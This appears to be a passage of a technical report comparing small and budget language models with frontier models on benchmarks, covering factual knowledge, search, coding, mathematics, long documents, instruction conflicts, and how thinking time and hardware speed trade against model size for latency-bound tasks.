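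Computation per token doesn't fully explain the differences in score, since Inkling 2 Mini has the same index score as Qwen3.8-27B with a fifth of the computation per token. It writes 38% more tokens, which makes up for some of the difference in computation. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that one can't identify the cause of a gap from the scores alone, because models also differ in training data, tool use and reasoning settings.

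A third proposed cause is that distillation may teach a small model to imitate the style of an expert answer without the ability behind it. Gudibande and colleagues found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), when they trained open models of up to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models improved little on tests of facts, code and reasoning, except on tasks that the training data covered well.

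That experiment used simple copying of finished answers, and newer methods do better. Inkling-Small learned partly from Inkling and was then trained on programming tasks for two more weeks. It overtook its teacher on reasoning, so it can't have learned only the teacher's style. But results still depend on which tasks the training covers. Fara1.5-9B came close to its teacher, GPT-5.4, on the kinds of site it had trained on, but not on kinds of web task that its training had neglected.

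### What looking things up repairs

A small model can use search to find a fact it doesn't know, such as the length of a warranty. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling 2 Mini leads open models of similar size on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, two tests of finding information on the web. This shows that a small model can learn to search well, but a comparison with models of similar size doesn't show whether it can match a frontier model.

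A model that can search may still answer falsely if it doesn't search when it needs to. If the shop's software looked up only the questions that the model declined, the AA-Omniscience results suggest that Muse Ember would still answer about 14% of questions falsely, and Inkling-Small about 41%, because they would answer those questions instead of declining them. The shop can avoid this by requiring a lookup for certain subjects, such as voltage or refunds, however confident the model is.

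Background knowledge is harder to replace with lookups. To interpret "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt", a model needs to have learned that Salt is a telecom provider. Without that knowledge, it may not recognize that there is anything to look up.

A model that finds the right document can still make the wrong decision. Every model in Sierra's banking tests can search the same collection of rules, yet Thinking Machines reports success rates of 15.5% for Inkling-Small and 23.7% for Inkling. Each search also adds another call, which takes at least a few tenths of a second if the model is hosted.

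### Coding

Budget hosted models do fairly well at repairing ordinary software. FrontierCode 2.0 tests models on changes to real open-source projects, grading each change by whether a maintainer would accept it. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. Haiku 5.5 scores 34.9%, about three quarters of the top score.

Muse Ember scores lower than Haiku on FrontierCode but higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and neither result is enough to show which is better at programming. Terminal-Bench has only 66 tasks, so Ember's eight-point lead is about five tasks. The software around the model can change a score by nearly as much. Haiku's rises from 32.8% to 39.2% in Meta's table, which uses the best published setup for each model.

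The gap is much wider in scientific programming. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research workflows, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as the work of specialists in fields from the life sciences to engineering. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of them, Haiku completed 20%, and most open models tested completed less than 10%. These tasks combine programming with specialist knowledge and many dependent steps, so a small model's weaknesses add up.

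Small open models can also do useful programming. Inkling 2 Mini solves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, while Thinking Machines reports 72.1% for the much larger Inkling 2 Small. Small models are particularly weak at writing code for unfamiliar interfaces, as the home-automation tests showed.

### Hard mathematics

Small models can be excellent at contest mathematics. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Weibo. It scored 74.4% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, compared with 70.0% for DeepSeek R1, which has 671B parameters. Contest problems suit specialised training because each has a single numerical answer that a program can check. On a science exam that requires broad knowledge, VibeThinker-1.5B scored far below large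 models.

Research problems are harder to train for, and the gap on them is still wide. The best current evidence comes from CritPt v2, a set of 70 physics problems that require long mathematical derivations. For its index, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved in every attempt. On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72%. The best open model in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is one of the strongest open models of any size, scored 45%.

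Cheaper models are improving quickly on these problems. Artificial Analysis reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 56% on CritPt v2, up from 34% for Inkling-Small. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65%. These three figures may include the easier problems, so they can't be compared directly with Astra's 72%.

### Long documents

On tasks that use professional documents, cheap models are closer to the frontier than their overall scores suggest. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the GDP.pdf benchmark as 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. Each task has about 13 criteria written by experts, and an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them.

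Muse Ember and GPT-6 Luna both scored 22.8% in Meta's table, against 33% for the leader. Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model, scored 26.2% in September. If the criteria were independent, Ember's score would mean it met about 89% of them, and the leader's about 92%. A difference of about three points on individual criteria would then produce a ten-point gap in answers that meet every criterion. Errors probably cluster in the hardest documents, so the 89% and 92% are only rough estimates.

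Even the best model fails two thirds of the tasks by this standard, so a company shouldn't let any of them handle such documents without a check. If a person checks every answer anyway, a cheap model that misses one criterion in nine may be good enough.

Thinking Machines' research model did better on two tests of long prompts, GraphWalks and MRCR, when it made additional passes through the same layers. This suggests that small models' trouble with long texts comes at least partly from limited computation, unlike their trouble remembering facts.

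### Conflicting instructions

An agent often receives conflicting instructions. A shop might instruct its agent not to give refunds without approval, while a customer demands one immediately and, according to an attached document, a manager has already agreed. The model has to prioritize these correctly.

*IHEval* (2025) tested how models handle instructions from different sources, using 3,538 examples in which the instructions either agreed or conflicted. Every model did much worse when they conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. These models are now old, so the result is more useful as evidence that resolving conflicts is a separate skill than as an estimate of how well current models do it.

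More recent tests have mixed results. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a restriction, and Muse Ember still scores as well as GPT-6 Astra. In AgentFloor's tests, Gemma 4 26B was about as good as GPT-5 at resolving conflicts between sources, but it completed none of the long plans with lasting constraints. Small models may be able to choose between two instructions in front of them but still lose track of one they received many steps earlier. Ordinary code can enforce restrictions such as a refund limit, whichever model is in use.

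### How far behind the frontier are they?

Small models can trail the frontier by anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, depending on the kind of model and the skill. Mid-priced hosted models catch up fastest. Artificial Analysis published its first results for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By September 29, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol was within one point of Astra on the index then in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original Astra on November 17, eleven weeks after Astra's first results, at about 15% of the cost per task.

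The budget models cost a twentieth as much per token as Sol, and their lag is less uniform. Muse Ember matched GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA after 67 days but was still 21 points behind it on the index as a whole.

AA-Briefcase tests models on long business projects and ranks them with Elo ratings, as in chess. Artificial Analysis set the scale so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2026, has a rating of 1,000. Muse Ember, which came about half a year later, has 1,521. By the usual Elo formula, Ember would win about 95% of head-to-head comparisons with GPT-5.5, though it had the advantage of running at maximum effort. It would still lose about 84% of comparisons with the current leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has a rating of 1,812.

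Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best small open models that can run on a single gaming graphics card were six to twelve months behind the frontier. VibeThinker-1.5B fits that range, because it overtook DeepSeek R1 on contest problems about ten months after R1's release. Neither result applies to factual knowledge, where a small model may never catch up with an old large one if its parameters can't hold the facts.

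### Do good scores carry over to new tasks?

Some of the apparent catching up disappears when the tests change. On the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 42. On the current version, they score 57 and 28, so the gap grew from 11 points to 29. The gap between the leader and the best open model of any size grew from 3 points to 12.

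The new tests are more difficult and demand more specialist knowledge, which probably explains much of the wider gap. Developers may also have trained their models on the old public questions, or on very similar ones, which is harder to do now that private test sets and hidden answers make up 60% of the index. But open models are furthest behind on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond (a set of 1,000 expert questions), both of which Artificial Analysis lists as public.

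The results for five open models in Thinking Machines' coding table show what can carry over. One of those models, Inkling 2 Small, has 594B parameters, so these aren't results for small models.

| Model | DeepSWE | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.0% | 28.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 72.1% | 25.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 63.4% | 14.2% |
| Muse Spark Open | 60.0% | 7.6% |

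Both tests rank the five models in the same order, but the top model solves 1.3 times as many DeepSWE tasks as the bottom one and scores almost four times as high on FrontierCode. A developer could use DeepSWE, the easier test, to choose among these five, but not to judge how much worse a cheaper model would do on harder work.

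## Can longer thinking make up for size in the time available?

Longer thinking can make up for a model's small size if the task requires working something out and allows several seconds for it. Within a second it usually can't, because a small model doesn't generate text fast enough to think for long. In that case, a larger model that answers immediately is often better. Training a small model to think briefly has worked in simple games. Faster chips would also help, though they speed up large models too.

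### What thinking adds and what it uses up

A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token. Thinking gets around this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and then read it as input. Suppose the shop replaces faulty kettles within 60 days of delivery, or 90 days for members. A member received a kettle on September 3 and complains on November 20. To answer "yes" or "no" immediately, the model has to find both dates, count the days, check the membership and pick the right limit in one pass. If it first writes "78 days, member, limit 90", it then only has to compare 78 with 90. Thinking can't supply the rule if the model never learned it and it isn't in the prompt.

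These notes take up the time that a small model saves. The room for them is

tokens available = (time allowed − network − prefill) × tokens per second

If the user waits one second, and the network and prefill take 0.3 seconds, the model has 0.7 seconds to think and answer.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Tokens in 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, hosted | 118 | 83 |
| Qwen3-1.7B on a B300 shared by 16 users | 157 | 110 |
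| Qwen3-1.7B on a B300 with one user | 445 | 310 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras processors | up to 750 | 525 |

A model can easily produce a label in the time available, but not an agent's reasoning. In tests by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, an average reasoning turn takes 2.46 seconds on a B300, enough time for about 1,100 tokens. The table also shows that a large model on specialized hardware can generate more reasoning tokens per second than a 1.7B model on an ordinary processor.

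On the same hardware, a smaller model can write more tokens in a given time, but the increase is smaller than the reduction in size. In 0.7 seconds on a B300, Qwen2.5-0.5B can write roughly 550 tokens and Llama 3.1 8B about 180, so the smaller model would have to make up for being sixteen times smaller by thinking for three times as many tokens.

### What the effort setting changes

In Willison's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 took 7 seconds to draw a pelican on a bicycle at low effort and 5 minutes 9 seconds at maximum effort. The prices imply about 1,900 and 67,600 output tokens, or between 220 and 270 tokens a second both times, so the second drawing took longer because the model wrote more. Only the low-effort drawing had a bad bicycle frame, which suggests that most of the improvement came with the first step up in effort.

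Developers who call Haiku 5.5 from their own software can turn reasoning off at high effort and below, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. This lets them avoid the delay and price of thinking tokens when they only need a label. Willison wrote that users can't turn reasoning off, which is true in the Claude app.

Leaving thinking on at low effort doesn't guarantee a fast answer. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the model will still think about a hard enough message. A cap on output tokens stops the model, but it may do so before the model has answered. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that at medium effort, Haiku's default, the model might skip thinking on simple requests.

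At lower effort, the model also makes fewer and shorter tool calls, and Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts Haiku is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. In the shop, it might not check for an existing replacement order. A developer can change the effort during a conversation without losing the prompt cache, so the agent could use low effort for routine lookups and higher effort before it ships anything.

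Each increase in effort tends to improve results less than the one before. GPT-6 Astra gains nine points on the Intelligence Index from low to medium effort, but only three more at high effort, where Artificial Analysis measured 8 minutes per task. Maximum effort adds another two points and takes 11 minutes longer.

Raising the budget model GPT-5.6 Luna from extra-high to maximum effort doubles its cost per task, from $0.09 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Luna*) to $0.18 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*). At maximum effort, Luna writes 41,000 output tokens per task, which takes nearly six minutes.

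If only money matters, a small model that thinks for longer can still be good value. Raschka describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Terra and Sol, as having different sizes and training budgets. He suggests that Luna at extra-high effort may be both better and cheaper than Sol at medium effort. This is the clearest case of longer thinking making up for size, but it involves coding tasks that run for minutes.

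### Tests that charge models for delay

Ordinary benchmarks measure the benefit of longer thinking but not the harm done by the delay. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a fighting game and a trading task, where late decisions are worth less. Giving up some quality for speed raised the win rate in Street Fighter by up to 80% and the daily trading yield by up to 26.52%. The best balance between speed and quality differed from task to task.

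*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measures accuracy and delay separately. In each of its eight scenarios, a program uses a model's latest answer until a newer one arrives. In one, a call-centre program has to stop recording while a customer reads out card details, and a late answer leaves the recorder running. With each update, the model receives the situation and the written rules, then answers six or seven questions. The program combines two to five of these answers into one decision, which counts as right only if all the answers it uses are right.

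The table's last column gives the share of time the program was applying the right decision, averaged over versions of the scenarios with updates every 0.5 to 8 seconds. Jev and Kev-27B are decision models. Kev-27B ran on a graphics processor in the same machine as the test, so it had no network delay.

| Model | Thinking | Right, ignoring delay | Median time | Right over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
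| GPT-5.6 Luna | off | 43.5% | 1.31 s | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low effort | 89.9% | 2.44 s | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | off | 81.9% | 1.36 s | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low effort | 95.8% | 2.13 s | 52.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 25.6% | 1.44 s | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low effort | 95.3% | 3.66 s | 36.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | low effort | 99.9% | 2.35 s | 49.5% |
| Jev | none | 62.4% | 0.23 s | 58.5% |
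| Kev-27B | none | 72.6% | 0.53 s | 62.2% |

A little thinking greatly improved the budget models' judgment. Each decision combined 3.6 answers on average, so if errors were independent, Haiku's accuracy on each answer rose from about 68% to 99%. Yet with reasoning switched off, the same model had scored 0.90 at spotting telecom customers who want to leave. Applying several rules to a changing record seems to need much more reasoning than making a single judgment about one message.

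The thinking also made the answers late. In 56% of cases, Haiku's decision was right for an earlier situation but out of date when it arrived. Anthropic promotes Haiku 5.5 for voice agents and live support, but even without thinking it took 1.44 seconds to answer here. That delay doesn't rule the model out for speech, because a voice system could start speaking before the whole answer was ready.

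Comparing Luna with Terra shows whether thinking can replace size. Ignoring delay, Luna with some thinking beat the larger Terra without any, by 89.9% to 81.9%. Against the clock, Terra without thinking was right 55.5% of the time and Luna with thinking only 45.5%. A simple formula accounts for most of this:

share of time right ≈ accuracy × (1 − delay ÷ average time between changes)

The formula works as long as the delay is shorter than the gaps between changes. With updates every two seconds, the right decision changes about every 5.2 seconds. For Terra without thinking, the formula gives 0.819 × (1 − 1.36 ÷ 5.2), or 60%, and Lin and Wang measured 61.3%. For Jev, it gives 60%, and they measured 59.5%.

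By the same formula, Luna with thinking does better than Terra without it only if the right decision changes less often than about once every 13.5 seconds. Thinking is easily the better choice for a kettle complaint that stays the same while the model works, but the larger model that answers at once does better on a live phone call. GPT-6 Astra, the frontier model, also weakens the case for a small model that thinks, because at low effort it took no longer than Luna and was almost always right, though at a far higher price.

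Luna's thinking added 1.13 seconds, enough time for roughly 130 tokens at its usual speed. A B300 serving one user could generate that many within a second. But Luna is a hosted model of unknown size, and a 1.7B model may gain much less from 130 tokens of thinking.

### When thinking doesn't pay

Reasoning didn't bring Qwen3 32B up to GPT-5's pass rate in the AgentFloor tests of tool use. Karmakar and Chatterjee report that with reasoning on, it passed 48% of its runs, compared with about 60% for GPT-5, and took 89.8 seconds per passed task, more than twice as long as GPT-5. Part of the difference in time may come from hardware, since the open models didn't run on OpenAI's servers. The results also don't prove that reasoning made Qwen3 worse.

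Stopping a model partway through its thinking can be worse than not letting it think at all. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested two large DeepSeek models on games that keep running while the model decides. In one comparison, V3, which doesn't produce long reasoning, scored 0.39 out of 1, while R1, which does, scored 0.01 when the researchers cut it off at the time limit. R1 usually hadn't chosen a move by then, so the game continued without one.

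Too little thinking can also be expensive, because a badly chosen action leads to more actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. In the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort for a total of $38,166, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. It probably needed fewer calls at maximum effort because it chose better moves, but the published figures don't include times.

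Preserving the model's reasoning from one request to the next helped more than having it reason longer. In a second setup, where the software did this, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, including no reasoning effort, and low effort cost $21,298. Astra is a frontier model, but any agent that has to work out its plan again at every call can waste effort in the same way.

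### A fast model and a slow one side by side

A program can also run two models at once, so that the slow one thinks while the fast one keeps up. Wen and colleagues built such a system, AgileThinker, from R1 and V3:

1. R1 starts planning from the current position and continues while the game goes on.
2. Shortly before each move is due, V3 receives the latest position and whatever R1 has written so far.
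3. V3 chooses the move in the time that remains.

This differs from a cascade, in which the second model starts only after the first has finished. It also differs from earlier two-model designs, in which the fast model either did not use the slow model's reasoning or waited for it to finish.

The researchers used three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food that soon disappears, and cooking with a partner. When they cut the time per move from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 for R1 alone, but only from 0.90 to 0.58 for the pair. When they made the games harder, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 for V3 alone and from 0.88 to 0.50 for the pair. The pair's advantage also held when they measured time in minutes instead of tokens.

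| Player | Road crossing | Snake | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| R1 alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

In that test, however, each move lasted six minutes, and neither model is small. The results support the design but provide little evidence about one-second deadlines.

Lin and Wang tried a simpler arrangement on their much faster scenarios, in which a fast model and a slow model both receive every update. The program applies the fast model's answer first, then corrects it when the slow model's answer arrives. Perplexity Decider, a 27B decision model, was right 63.4% of the time alone and 69.5% with corrections from GPT-6 Astra, the best result in the study. Kev-27B rose from 62.2% to 66.8% with corrections from Terra without thinking.

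Pairing a slower model with a fast one that is often wrong gives worse results than using the slower model alone. Kev-4B got only 22% of decisions right, even ignoring delay. With the same corrections from Terra, it reached 43.8%, but Terra alone reached 55.5%. Each new wrong answer from Kev-4B replaced an earlier Terra answer that was often still right.

The program also needs a rule for late corrections. With updates every second, Jev was right 56.7% of the time. Adding Terra at low effort lowered this to 49.4% when its late answers could overwrite newer ones. In one case, Jev had correctly restarted a presenter's video, and a tenth of a second later Terra's answer to the previous update stopped it again for two seconds. Numbering the updates and discarding any answer to an older update brought accuracy back to 56.7%, no better than Jev alone.

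Lin and Wang combined separate recordings of each model, so they didn't measure whether two models running together would slow each other down. Even their best pair applied a wrong decision almost a third of the time. The design is safer when the fast answer makes no commitments. In the shop's chat window, a small model could acknowledge the cracked lid within a second while a slower model checks the warranty, as long as the first reply doesn't promise a replacement.

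### Training a model to think within a limit

A small model can learn to think briefly. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to play Frogger and Snake while the game advanced after every 50 to 400 tokens, whether or not the model had chosen a move. A 4B model on a B300 would write that many tokens in about 0.1 to 1 second. The paper changed the usual training in three ways. The table adds these changes one at a time and shows the reward in Snake at three token limits, where 1 is the best possible score.

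| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| The model also sees new positions while it thinks | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The limit also tightens gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The second change stops the model from finishing a plan for a position that no longer exists. The third lets it learn to play well with a limit of 1,600 tokens before it has to play fast. Training under a tight limit from the start gave worse results.

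Even very short thinking helped. On the kinds of task it had trained on, the model earned 33% more reward on average than a version trained to move without thinking. On game variants left out of the training, it averaged a reward of 83%, compared with 18% for AgileThinker, which was built from the same 4B model. A small model may therefore gain more from this training than from a second copy thinking alongside it, though two simple games are limited evidence. To train a customer-service model this way, a company would need a simulation of live conversations that can score every reply.

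The smallest models struggle most without written reasoning. In Lin and Wang's test, Kev-4B, which had extra training for making decisions, got 22% of decisions right, compared with 18% for an ordinary Qwen3.5-4B read in a similar way. Kev-9B got 30% and Kev-27B got 73%. Going from 9B to 27B added 43 points and 0.3 seconds. Luna's thinking added a similar 46 points but took 1.1 seconds, so adding parameters was the faster way to improve, though the two measurements come from different models and hardware.

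Better training can also reduce the need for size without any extra thinking. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling-Small scored 31.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, while the older and larger Inkling scored 29.7%. The smaller model scored higher at every thinking budget, so its lead can't come from thinking longer. But Inkling-Small is too large to run on an ordinary laptop, so its results don't show what a laptop-sized model can do.

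### What faster chips would change

Faster hardware lets the same model write more tokens in the same time. At the speed Exstill estimates for its planned chip, a 1.7B model could write almost 14,000 tokens in the 0.7 seconds available, compared with 310 on the B300. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that a reasoned answer to a financial question would take 44 milliseconds instead of 1.68 seconds.

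Exstill's estimate of 57 milliseconds for an average reasoning turn uses text from its 4B agent, which did well in the customer-service tests, but the speed of its chip design for the smaller 1.7B model. At the 14,000 tokens a second that Exstill estimates for its 4B chip design, the same turn would take about 80 milliseconds. A user wouldn't notice the difference. The larger uncertainty is that nobody has built either chip, so both speeds are untested.

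Faster writing could save many minutes on long jobs. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that tools took about 12% of the time in its test of long business projects. It estimated that Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, would need 28.5 minutes per task, including 3.1 for tools. Writing ten times as fast would cut the total to under six minutes. An agent that works through an old program's screens would gain much less, because it spends more of its time waiting for the next screen.

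More tokens don't give a small model the judgment of a large one. The agents in Wen and colleagues' timed games had about 8,000 tokens for each six-minute move. Exstill's chip could generate that many in 0.4 seconds, but from a 1.7B model rather than R1. It is uncertain whether those tokens would be as useful, since even GPT-6 Astra gained only two points when it went from high to maximum effort.
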